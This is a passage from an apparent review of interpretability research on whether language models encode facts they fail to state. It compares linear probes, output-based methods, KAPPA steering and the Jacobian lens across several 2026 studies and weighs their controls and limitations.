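The probe beat greedy decoding by 2.5 points, a relative improvement of 12%. It beat choosing the most probable sample by 1.4 points, a small gain for a thousand samples per question. The researchers put more weight on the finding that adding the correct answers missing from the samples would have gained another 8.3 points. No method of choosing among the samples can recover those points, because the model does not write the answers.

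The last row shows the opposite case, in which the model wrote a right answer at least once but the probe preferred a wrong one. This happened for about 21% of the questions, more than twice as often as the probe ranked first a right answer that the model never wrote. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the right answers in the last row were lucky guesses, which seems plausible for answers that appear once or twice in a thousand samples.

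Gemma's results fit this account least well. Gemma had the largest gap in K, yet the probe improved its accuracy by only 1.0 point, and adding the missing answers brought only 3.9 more. The table also omits P(True), the strongest external method, so it cannot show that choosing well requires access to hidden states.

A smaller experiment suggests that more rows would be useful. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* used a probe to choose among four sampled answers. On 39 questions with both right and wrong samples, the probe chose correctly 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line chose correctly 35 times. Most of the gain over chance came from avoiding answers that were cut off or had no readable result. Short names offer fewer such clues but may still offer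 some.

### What the probe learned from its training

The probe learned from thousands of labelled answers, while the external methods used the model as it was. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from this training. For example, it could have learned what right answers to these four kinds of question tend to look like.

The training set probably contains one such clue because of how the researchers built it. They kept a right answer only if it matched Wikidata's wording exactly, whereas the wrong answers came from sampling at temperature 2, which produces odder text. A probe could learn to favour tidy, database-style names, and the answers the researchers later added by hand all have that style. Style can't fully explain the Volvo example, where "BMW" and "BMW Group" look as tidy as "Volvo Buses". But a classifier trained on the same pairs without access to the model would show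 how well style alone separates right answers from wrong ones. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, which cites *Inside-Out*, recommends controls of this kind.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, raise a different concern, that probes for correctness may really detect which answer the model prefers. They measured preference by listing the options in several orders and averaging the model's scores for each option's letter. They then trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the preferred one as the positive example. On a set of science questions, the answer these probes ranked highest was correct 70–83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50–65% for length-normalised string probability. So a probe can outperform string probability even when its training data contains no correct answers.

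In another test, they did train probes on correctness, but used only questions where the model preferred the wrong answer. These probes did worse than string probability in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

In the *Inside-Out* training pairs, the right answer was always the model's first choice, so the probe may have learned to track either correctness or the model's preference. It evidently didn't learn string probability, which would not have put "Volvo Buses" first. But it could still have learned a preference that the model would reveal if it saw all the candidates together. Yu and colleagues did not compare their probes with P(True), so their results don't explain why the *Inside-Out* probe beat that method too.

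Gekhman and colleagues anticipated some of these worries. They removed training questions that overlapped with the test facts, and they used a linear probe, which has little capacity to work out the answers itself. Halving the training set hardly changed the probe's performance. They also point out that they only set out to show that hidden knowledge exists, and one successful internal method is enough for that. This is a fair defence of using a single probe, but the definition also requires the probe to beat every external method, and they tested only three.

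### How many external methods are there?

Taken literally, the requirement may be impossible to meet for some probes. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and about 4,000 numbers in its last hidden state. Someone with all the token probabilities could in principle calculate that hidden state, so a linear probe on the last layer is equivalent to a weighted sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. If such sums count as external methods, no last-layer probe can demonstrate hidden knowledge. The argument does not apply directly to middle layers, because their information may be lost before the last layer. Still, "hidden" only makes sense relative to a limit on how complex the processing of the output can be, and the definition sets no such limit.

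The experiment left out two simple external methods. One is P(True) with solved examples in the prompt. The researchers gave the model only the question and the proposed answer, although Kadavath and colleagues had found P(True) far more informative with examples. Examples would also have given P(True) some of the labelled data that the probe had. But they might not have helped much here. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a very small model answered "yes" to every proposed logical conclusion, valid or not. Four worked examples raised its accuracy from 50% to 82%, mostly by shifting its cut-off between "yes" and "no". Its AUROC, which measures ranking, rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, and K depends only on ranking.

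The other missing method is to show the model all the candidates and let it choose. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. Its internal method used a direction in the hidden states, found by subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones on 50 questions. On three multiple-choice knowledge tests, this method beat the probability of the answer's text in 34 of 36 comparisons, but it lost all 36 to the best method based on the option letters, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. The hidden states therefore seem to hold more or less than the output depending on which output is measured.

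This is the most serious challenge to the inference from *Inside-Out*, though not a refutation. Armstrong and colleagues used exam-style questions with a few options. We can't expect the same reliability from a question that lists 200 possible spouses as lettered options. For long lists, a knockout tournament in which the model chooses between two candidates at a time would be more practical.

Other studies from 2026 ask how much hidden states add once the output has been used well, and most find a modest amount:

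- On the logical conclusions, the yes-or-no probabilities already ranked the answers well. The probe raised the AUROC from 0.887 to 0.964 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only from 0.980 to 0.989 in one with 8 billion.
- Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the signal from probes, on average across 14 models. Methods based on the output could not recover the rest.
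- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a combination of output measures. For multiple-choice answers, this raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, where the output measures were already close to perfect, it added at most 0.004.

None of these studies repeated the *Inside-Out* design. In particular, the logic task's prompt contains everything needed for the verdict, whereas a question about a bus tests what the model has stored. Still, the studies make it likely that a better set of external methods would have narrowed the 40% gap. It might not have closed the gap completely, since a small gap remained in all three studies.

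### Would another prompt bring the answer out?

The definition of K averages over different wordings of a question, but the experiment used only one, because sampling and marking a thousand answers takes a lot of computation. The researchers say that they did not try to optimise the instructions and that a carefully written prompt might do much better. So the finding that a model never wrote an answer in a thousand attempts applies only to the prompt it was given.

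That prompt asked for only a name. It also told Llama and Mistral to try to answer, but to reply "None" if they could not. Tao and colleagues found that allowing a model to say "unsure" suppresses some correct answers, so the "None" option may have suppressed a few here. It cannot explain the overall result, because Gemma had the largest gap and its prompt had no such option.

Asking for only the name probably matters more, because it leaves no room for the kind of reasoning that helps models recall stored facts. Gekhman and colleagues took half of the questions in *Thinking to Recall* from the same four relations, and they interpret the gains from reasoning as a sign that reasoning exposes hidden knowledge.

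On this rival reading, the probe found facts that were merely hard to reach from one terse question, so "hidden" would describe a fact relative to a prompt and not the fact itself. This would not make the probe's result wrong, because the information must be in the model for a better prompt to bring it out. But scoring the answers after the model has reasoned is also an external method. If it ranked them as well as the probe did, the knowledge would not be hidden under the formal definition.

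The reasoning experiments used Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 32B, so they don't show whether reasoning would have led Llama, Mistral and Gemma to write the answers they missed. It is reasonable to guess that it would have, but nobody seems to have checked this fact by fact.

### Larger models

Gekhman and colleagues used only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters because of the cost, and no one seems to have repeated the full design on a much larger model. The closest extension is *Revealing economic facts* (2025), which covered models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering. It compared the economic statistics that the models wrote with estimates from a linear model trained on the models' hidden states and a few dozen known values. The hidden-state estimates were often more accurate, especially for less common statistics.

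This shows that larger models also carry usable information that their written answers leave out. But written answers are the weakest external method, and the study lacked the safeguard used in *Inside-Out*, which ranked rival answers to the same question. An estimate can also be good even if the model hasn't stored the figure. For example, if hidden states record roughly how rich a region is, a linear model can learn to estimate the unemployment rate from that. This is less of a worry because the study found that estimates could beat the written answers even without training data for the statistic in question.

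Other results suggest that the gap shrinks as models improve. On the logical conclusions, it had almost disappeared at 4 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues found one test where hidden states beat the option letters, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. The advantage reached 41.3 points and appeared in 11 of their 12 models, but not in Qwen2.5 14B, one of the largest. In *Thinking to Recall*, the weaker models gained most from reasoning, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that those models have more hidden knowledge. But they measured the gains relative to each model's score without reasoning, and a low starting score makes a large relative gain easier.

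## Probes on multiple choice, causal questions, reasoning errors and images

*Inside-Out* tested short factual answers in three small models. Five studies from 2026 compare probes with outputs on multiple-choice tests, stories about causes, multi-step arithmetic, facts traced to the training data, and diagrams. All five report that hidden states contain information that the models' answers do not reflect. As with *Inside-Out*, however, some of the probes' advantage may come from their labelled training examples.

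A control with random labels, like Hewitt and Liang's, only partly addresses this problem, because it tests only whether the probe is memorising labels. If right answers share a feature, a probe can learn that feature from the real labels and apply it to new questions. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the feature and the right answers, so the probe would do well with real labels and badly with shuffled ones, just as it would if it were reading the model's knowledge.

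### Choosing among options

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the hidden state just before a model names its choice. The knowledge probe learned to predict the right option, and the prediction probe learned to predict the option the model would pick. Each question appeared with its options in several orders, so a probe could not gain from favouring one position. The table compares the accuracy of the models' choices with that of the knowledge probe on new questions.

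| Test | Chance | Llama 3.1 8B | Its probe | Qwen2.5 7B | Its probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 25% | 56.7% | 76.3% | 58.8% | 80.1% |
| BBQ (bias about age) | 33% | 59.9% | 89.1% | 83.2% | 92.5% |
| BBH (algorithmic reasoning) | 25% | 45.1% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 55.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25% | 32.6% | 36.6% | 47.8% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions, sciences) | 25% | 54.7% | 54.9% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
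| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 33% | 85.0% | 85.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The probe's lead is large on truthfulness and bias and almost zero on the two science tests. Across all five tests of factual knowledge, it ranged from −0.6 to 3.4 points. Park and colleagues found that the two probes' scores correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 on tests with a small gap and at 0.61 to 0.68 on tests with a large one. So on factual questions, a probe trained on the right answers mostly reproduced the model's own choice.

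Park and colleagues count reasoning among the areas with a large gap, mainly because the probe and the model often chose different options. On GSM8K, Llama and the probe chose the same option only 54% of the time. But both were wrong on roughly two-thirds of the problems, so their disagreement is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

On BBQ, the probe could have learned from its labels that "undetermined" is often the right answer, whereas Llama had no such examples. That answer is right for about half the questions, because the text gives no way to tell, for example, which of two people was forgetful. Llama chose it in only 13–27% of cases, and the probe in 38–51%. A probe may also do better on TruthfulQA by learning to avoid the answer that most people would give.

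To apply either rule, the probe still needs information from the hidden states, such as whether the text settles the question. So the model may represent the relevant facts, while the probe learns from the labels how to use them. Exam questions have no similar rule to learn, which would explain why the probe gains so little on them.

The gap on TruthfulQA shrinks as models get larger but does not disappear. For the Qwen3 models, it was 22 points at 4 billion parameters, 14 at 14 billion and about 10 at 32 billion.

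### Making the choice follow the probe

Park and colleagues then tried to bring the models' choices into line with the knowledge probe, using a method they call KAPPA. It changes the hidden state while the model is answering:

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p)

Here h is the hidden state, and W holds the prediction probe's weights, with one column per option. The lists k and p contain the knowledge probe's and the prediction probe's scores for the options, including each probe's constants. This is the smallest change that makes the prediction probe's scores equal to k.

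Suppose a question has options A and B, and the hidden state is (2, 1, 0.5, 3). The first two numbers are the prediction probe's scores for A and B, so the model is about to choose A. The last two are the knowledge probe's scores, which are higher for B. KAPPA copies the knowledge scores into the first two places, giving (0.5, 3, 0.5, 3), and the model should now choose B. In the main experiments, Park and colleagues first multiplied the knowledge scores by 10 or 30, which pushes the model much harder towards the knowledge probe's answer.

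Applying KAPPA at six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose only from 58.8% to 64.1%, far below its probe's 80.1%. KAPPA also passes the probe's mistakes on to the model. On GSM8K, the probe for Qwen3 14B was less accurate than the model itself (56.6% against 63.5%), and applying KAPPA at one layer reduced the model's accuracy to 53.0%.

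These gains show that the prediction probe found directions that influence the model's choice. The knowledge probe may still have learned a rule from the labels instead of detecting knowledge the model already had, because KAPPA would pass on either one equally well. Transfer between tests was limited, as one would expect if each probe had learned something specific to its test, though probes trained on TruthfulQA raised agreement on BBQ's age questions by 5.7 points.

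Park and colleagues also removed the options and let Qwen2.5 7B write its answers. KAPPA raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% but lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 91.6% to 90.7%. The model solved over 90% of the mathematics problems when it could write freely, while the knowledge probe found the right option for only half of them. The model's multiple-choice score is therefore low because it has to answer at once.

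### Causal questions that contradict common sense

In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), the models read short stories and answered yes-or-no questions about causes. The main test used 80 items from the CLadder benchmark whose stories contradict common sense, for example by saying that smoking prevents lung cancer. Ding and Zhang trained the probe only on stories that agree with common sense, so it could not simply learn to contradict common sense.

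In nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and always answering "no" would be right 52.5% of the time. The probe also scored at least 91.9% at two layers fixed in advance, so its high accuracy wasn't just due to a lucky choice of layer.

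However, the probe and the yes-or-no question may not test the same thing. Ding and Zhang paired each question with its reverse, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer and whether lung cancer causes smoking, and the probe learned to separate the two directions. They acknowledge that the direction label partly coincides with the format of the question. A probe might therefore succeed by detecting the order in which the question names the two events, rather than what the story implies about them.

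Their random-label control can't exclude this. It gave each pair of events a random label, the same for both directions, and trained the probe to predict it. The probe scored 64–69% on average. Of the 31 pairs, 13 appeared in both the training and test data, so remembering those and guessing the rest would give about 71%. The control thus measures memory for particular events, and detecting only the direction of a question wouldn't help a probe predict the labels, because both directions have the same one.

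Two tests of whether probes transfer gave different results. Probes trained on one wording of the questions averaged 67% on other wordings, and several scored at chance. At the layer where transfer worked best, a probe trained on CLadder scored 84% and 91% on two parts of another benchmark. That benchmark uses nonsense words, so the probe had learned something beyond particular events. At another layer, which the study uses for several of its other tests, the probe scored 51% and 61%.

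The models can also express the direction of causation. When asked to choose between "smoking causes lung cancer" and "lung cancer causes smoking", they were right 95–100% of the time. Lettered options alone did not help, since Qwen2.5 7B scored below 40% when the options were "Yes, it causes it" and "No, it does not". Choosing a direction is easier than answering yes or no because it does not require deciding whether there is any causal link.

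Ding and Zhang put most weight on another set of stories, which separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. These stories give no evidence of a gap, since both the probe and the yes-or-no answers of Qwen2.5 14B were right on all 144 items. The study is good evidence that the form of a question can make a model fall back on common sense, but the difference between 97% and 50% is a poor estimate of how much the model knows and doesn't express.

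### Errors planted in a calculation

A model that works in steps may build on an earlier mistake without mentioning it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether the mistake can be detected from the model's hidden states. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some versions, they replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, for example by adding one, multiplying by ten or giving the wrong unit. They then trained a probe to tell these versions from the originals.

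The experiments covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. The probe's AUROC was between 0.985 and 0.997, where 0.5 is chance. The best measure based on the models' output probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69. Without extended reasoning, the models never expressed doubt in their answers.

Goel and colleagues checked whether the probe had memorised problems by testing it on new ones, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. They also left one kind of error out of training at a time, and the probe still detected the omitted kind with an AUROC above 0.91. These are good controls against memorising, but the wrong versions also differ from the originals in visible ways, such as the size of a number or its unit, and they acknowledge that such cues correlate with the label.

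The layers at which the signal appears suggest that these cues matter. At the last token, the AUROC was exactly 0.5 before the first layer, because every prompt ends the same way. A single layer raised it by between 0.38 and 0.41. One layer can gather the numbers in the prompt but can hardly check a calculation with several steps, so much of the signal probably comes from what wrong numbers look like. For example, in problems built from a fixed set of prices and rates, 241 may look odd where 240 would not. A classifier trained on the text alone would show how well such cues predict errors.

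The same probe could not predict which errors would spoil the final answer. Its AUROC for this was between 0.47 and 0.53. Goel and colleagues describe the result as knowing without saying, but the evidence is thin for three reasons:

- They used the score from the error detector and did not train a new probe to predict failure. Hidden states might contain information about failure that this score does not capture.
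- The models solved only 23–31% of the problems even without a planted error. With 86 problems per condition, at most 27 answers could change from right to wrong.
- The comparison group included problems that the model got wrong with or without the planted error, as well as problems that it solved despite the error.

The study also used the probe to try to correct errors. When the model rewrote the flagged step, the probe flagged an error in 32–39% of cases instead of 96–100%, but accuracy did not improve. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one the probe scored as least likely to be an error corrected four of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and made no correct answers wrong. Goel and colleagues claim only that the error can be decoded, not that the model uses the information.

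### Facts traced to the training data

Most studies test web-trained models, which may never have seen the facts they fail to give. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They searched the data for the names of people, places and other subjects, and had a language model write four-option questions from the passages containing those names. Some questions were about subjects that appeared very often in the data, and others were about subjects that appeared exactly once.

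Their main result is that OLMo 2 7B encodes rare facts "with high separability (84%)" but expresses them only 54% of the time. These percentages measure different things. The 54% is the share of questions the model answered correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The 84% is the average probability that a probe gave to the correct answers. A probe that gave every answer a probability of 0.84 would also score 84%, even though it could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

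Because the measures are not directly comparable, Ye and colleagues compare ranks. Among 24 combinations of model, prompt and type of fact, rare facts in the 7B model ranked ninth for the probe but twenty-third for accuracy. The same method gives an odd result for the largest model, the 32B. Its frequent facts ranked first for accuracy but last for the probe, which, taken at face value, would mean that it encoded the best-known facts worst of all.

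A fairer comparison uses another classifier in the same study. This classifier scores each option from the hidden states and picks the highest-scoring one, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy for both the classifier and the model.

| OLMo 2 model | Rare facts: model | Rare facts: classifier | Frequent facts: model | Frequent facts: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 90.8% |
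| 13B | 60.9% | 77.5% | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| 32B | 68.2% | 79.4% | 92.2% | 93.0% |

The gap on rare facts falls from 22 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. On frequent facts, it falls from 4 points to less than 1.

Even this comparison favours the classifier, which always picks its top option. The model's accuracy is an average over 11 answers, ten of them sampled at temperature 1, so its score can fall even when the right option is its most probable one. On rare facts, the 7B model's most frequent answer made up 74% of its answers on average. If the model was equally consistent when right and when wrong, that answer was correct for about 69% of the questions, which would reduce the gap from 22 points to about 7. Models are probably more consistent when they are right, so the true gap is likely between 7 and 22 points.

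The classifier may also have learned to recognize correct options by their style or detail, since a language model wrote the questions and its wrong options may differ from the right ones in these ways. Questions about facts that OLMo 2 never saw provide a control. A classifier that relies on such differences should still do well on them, whereas one that relies on stored facts should do badly.

When Ye and colleagues used questions about events after March 2025, the average probe score fell to 51–64%, from 71–83% on facts in the training data. The drop could mean that the probe reads stored facts, but it could also come from how the questions were selected. Ye and colleagues had removed every question that any of the three models answered correctly even once without seeing the options. A probe may do worse on the remaining questions, which the models fail, for reasons unrelated to training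 data.

Without this filter, the control is much less reassuring. On questions about current events, the average probe score was 81–83%, as high as on facts the models had seen. The classifier picked the right option for 67%, 75% and 75% of these questions in the three models, from smallest to largest, while the models themselves were right on 48%, 53% and 61%. The gap is about as large as on rare facts. Ye and colleagues note that older knowledge may be enough to answer some of these questions, so the classifier did not necessarily rely on style. It did much worse on a second set of news questions, at 38–46%. But given the current-events result, testing on unseen facts cannot rule out that the classifier learned from the labels.

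The study also asked the models whether their own answers were correct. The 32B model judged this correctly 84% of the time on academic facts from its training data, but only 55% of the time on the filtered news questions. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a loss of self-knowledge on unseen material. But a model that called all of its answers correct would have scored almost as well on the academic questions (83%) and lower on the news questions (44%), since those are the shares the 32B model answered correctly.

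### Diagrams

Vision-language models take images as well as text. A vision encoder turns small patches of the image into hidden states, which a language model processes together with the question. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) used diagrams of five labelled shapes joined by arrows.

The main model, Qwen3-VL 8B, named an arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time, where guessing gives 12.5%. It scored close to the chance level of 50% when asked which way an arrow points (53.9%) or whether a path of several arrows connects two shapes (55.9%).

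Yoshida and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of every image patch and every word of the question, at each layer. Some early probes were nearly perfect only because they used whatever colour was in a patch, without identifying the shape in question. The researchers therefore added diagrams in which the shape or arrow was missing, and an "absent" label. They trained the probes on random layouts and tested them on fixed layouts that the probes had not seen.

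Probes could read information about single shapes in the vision encoder, but the direction of an arrow was hard to read there. It became much easier to read in the language model, at the words naming the two shapes. A linear probe on one hidden state cannot trace an arrow across an image, so the model must already have combined the relevant information. The probe is therefore less likely to have learned the whole task from its labels. However, the labels did specify which arrows count as "forward", which the model had to understand from the question.

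The evidence about paths is weaker, with accuracy only slightly above chance across many layers. For image patches, the study also reports the best accuracy at any position, which overstates weak signals just as picking the best of many layers does. With 200 test diagrams per layout, the best of 100 probes guessing independently would reach about 59% on a two-way question. Training the same probes on shuffled labels and again taking the best position would show how high accuracy can get by chance.

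### Why the studies disagree about facts

In all the studies, testing a model with only one question format can badly underestimate what it knows. Qwen2.5 solves mathematics problems in writing that it gets wrong as multiple choice, and models that fail a yes-or-no question about causes can choose the right causal direction. The effect of model size varies across the studies. The gap narrows in larger models on TruthfulQA and on rare facts, but accuracy on the yes-or-no causal questions stays near chance even at 72 billion parameters.

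The results disagree most about facts. Park and colleagues found a gap of at most 3.4 points on factual tests, Ye and colleagues' figures imply a gap of 22 points on rare facts in their smallest model, and the *Inside-Out* probe had an average relative advantage of 40%.

How well known the facts are probably explains part of this. Exam questions mostly concern widely covered material, and OLMo 2 also shows only a small gap for frequent subjects. *Inside-Out* used obscure facts, most of which its models never wrote.

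The probes also work differently. Park and colleagues' probe reads a single hidden state after the model has seen all the options, so it may already reflect the model's choice. The *Inside-Out* probe and the OLMo 2 classifier score each answer separately, so they might detect an association that plays no part in the final choice. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Armstrong and colleagues also scored answers separately, and their method did worse than the probabilities of the option letters on exam-style questions.

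For well-known facts, the evidence is against a large gap when the model can see the options. For rare facts, a gap is plausible in small models, but the 22-point gap in OLMo 2 is partly due to random sampling and perhaps to clues in the options. *Inside-Out* did not have its models choose from a list.

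## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe can lead to better answers even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. For example, researchers can use probe scores to choose among sampled answers. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes.

In the toy model with three numbers in its hidden state, setting the third number to zero leaves the probability of "yes" at 0.731, so the model does not use the information that a probe can read there. Setting the first number to zero lowers the probability to 0.269, so the model does use that number.

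### Removing information and adding it

Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this logic to BERT. They removed a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden states, passed the altered states to the layer that predicts words, and measured how much the predictions changed. If a linear probe reads the property with weights w, the simplest way to remove it is:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

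After researchers remove the probe's direction from the hidden states, the probe gives every state the same score. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so researchers may have to repeat the removal several times. Elazar and colleagues found that high probe accuracy did not mean that BERT used the property to predict words.

This kind of test can give false positives and false negatives. Removing a direction also removes anything else that lies along it, so a change in behaviour is evidence that the model uses the information only if removing random directions changes behaviour less. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may have a second copy of the information in a form that the probe missed.

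Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, added information instead. They used questions with answers marked true or false to identify attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions) and directions linked to true answers. They then shifted the model's internal states along those directions as it answered. Later attempts at steering, such as KAPPA, have had mixed results. Successful steering doesn't show that the model already had the knowledge, because the labelled answers may have supplied it.

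### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a way of finding directions without labels. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It works as follows:

1. Take the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. Calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change the last layer's hidden state, both at that position and at every later position t′. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian.
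2. Average the matrices over all pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. This gives one matrix per layer: J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.
3. To read a hidden state h, multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual rescaling and its unembedding, W_U: lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).
4. Rank the tokens by their scores. The top ones are the words that this hidden state, on average, makes the model more likely to write now or later.

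Averaging over prompts separates a concept from its use in one prompt. Suppose strengthening a direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 on each of four prompts, and also raises the score of "eight" by 4 on the one prompt that asks about legs. The average increase is 2 for "spider" and 1 for "eight". If only one prompt in a thousand asked about legs, the average increase for "eight" would be close to zero.

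A trained probe needs labelled examples, detects one property the researcher has chosen, and may rely on information that the model doesn't use. The J-lens has no labels to learn a task from, and it selects directions by their average effect on the output. Its main limitation is having only one direction per token, so it can miss concepts that no single token expresses. An average effect also doesn't prove that the model uses a direction in a particular prompt, so researchers still need to test the lens's readings with interventions.

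An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, as if every layer used the same format as the final one. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the J-lens with the logit lens on the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

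### Changing an unstated step

Gurnee and colleagues mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but they found it in the middle layers with the J-lens.

They then exchanged "spider" for "ant". If V holds the J-lens directions for the two words, and c lists how much of each the hidden state contains, the swap is:

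h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

For example, if the hidden state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", after the swap it contains 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything outside those two directions stays the same. The swap changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". On 50 two-step questions of this kind, it produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

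The "ant" direction might partly encode "6". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers at different depths in the model. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

Another experiment tested how much of what a probe reads is used by the model. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built an ordinary probe for the unstated concept from differences between average hidden states. They split the probe's direction into a part that at most 25 J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance.

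| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held fixed | 6% |

So most of the probe's direction had little influence on these answers, and most of the influence came from the J-lens part. The rest may still matter for other tasks. But a probe that reads a concept accurately can evidently consist mostly of information the model is not using for the question at hand.

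Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a single swap of "France" for "China" that changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. It argues that the swap would have changed at most one answer if the model had a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. The argument is persuasive for France, but across 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 gave the expected answer, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap. The model may represent these concepts in another form, or may not use a shared representation for them.

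### Using a fact without consulting its name

In the experiments most relevant to unexpressed knowledge, researchers gave the model several tasks that depend on the same fact. In one set, the model read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states at the question. In the other, the fact was the length of a line of text, and they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

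| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it does) | Yes | Yes |
| Give the line's length in characters | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
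| Continue the text with similar line breaks | Break in about the right place | Same place |

The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. The swap changed the answers when the model had to report the fact or reason from it, but hardly affected tasks the model can do automatically.

The Spanish passage is still in the prompt after the swap, so the model could continue it by picking up the language again from the text. But the passage was also there when the model named the language, and that answer changed with the swap. The two tasks therefore draw on different representations, even if the model relies on the text to continue the passage.

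The two facts also differ in what the lens could read. "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in all the language tasks, although the model used it in only some of them. A model can therefore use decodable information for one question and not for another. For line length, numbers appeared only when the question required them. The lens found almost none while the model was breaking lines correctly, so the model was using information that the lens could not read. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact.

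A model can therefore act on information without putting it in the form it uses for reporting. But in both cases the model could state the fact when asked. Both facts were also properties of the text in front of it, whereas a model has to learn who makes the Volvo B58 during training. These experiments make it more plausible that a model could use a stored fact it fails to state, but they don't provide an example.

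Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to write next. The heaviest removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. Scores on multiple-choice exam questions and on judging whether sentences are acceptable barely changed. On trivia questions that required a written answer, the altered Sonnet 4.5 scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5. This pattern resembles the gap between recall and recognition, and suggests that recall depends more on the J-lens directions. But the exam and trivia tests use different questions, so confirming this would require testing the same facts in both formats.

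### Reviews and replications

The study's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible to people when their brains make it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic published three invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

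The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, objected that a draft had not shown the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace seen in brains. They also thought about 25 active concepts was too many. Gurnee and colleagues responded with new experiments. When they blended the inputs for two country names, the early layers reflected the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the hidden state settled close to one country or the other. In lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words at once, which means that many of the 25 active directions probably belong to the same few ideas. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of a limited capacity, but are not yet convinced that the limits resemble those in people.

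Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, find strong evidence that some representations are available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single connected system. The J-lens selects directions by their influence on future words, so it is less surprising that they also have wide influence inside the model. This objection does not undermine the Spanish and line-length results, because those depend on which tasks a swap affects, not on whether the directions form one system.

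The third reviewer, Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in such a form. With two collaborators, Nanda tried to replicate the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model:

- Swaps had a weak but positive effect on which item the model said it had thought of.
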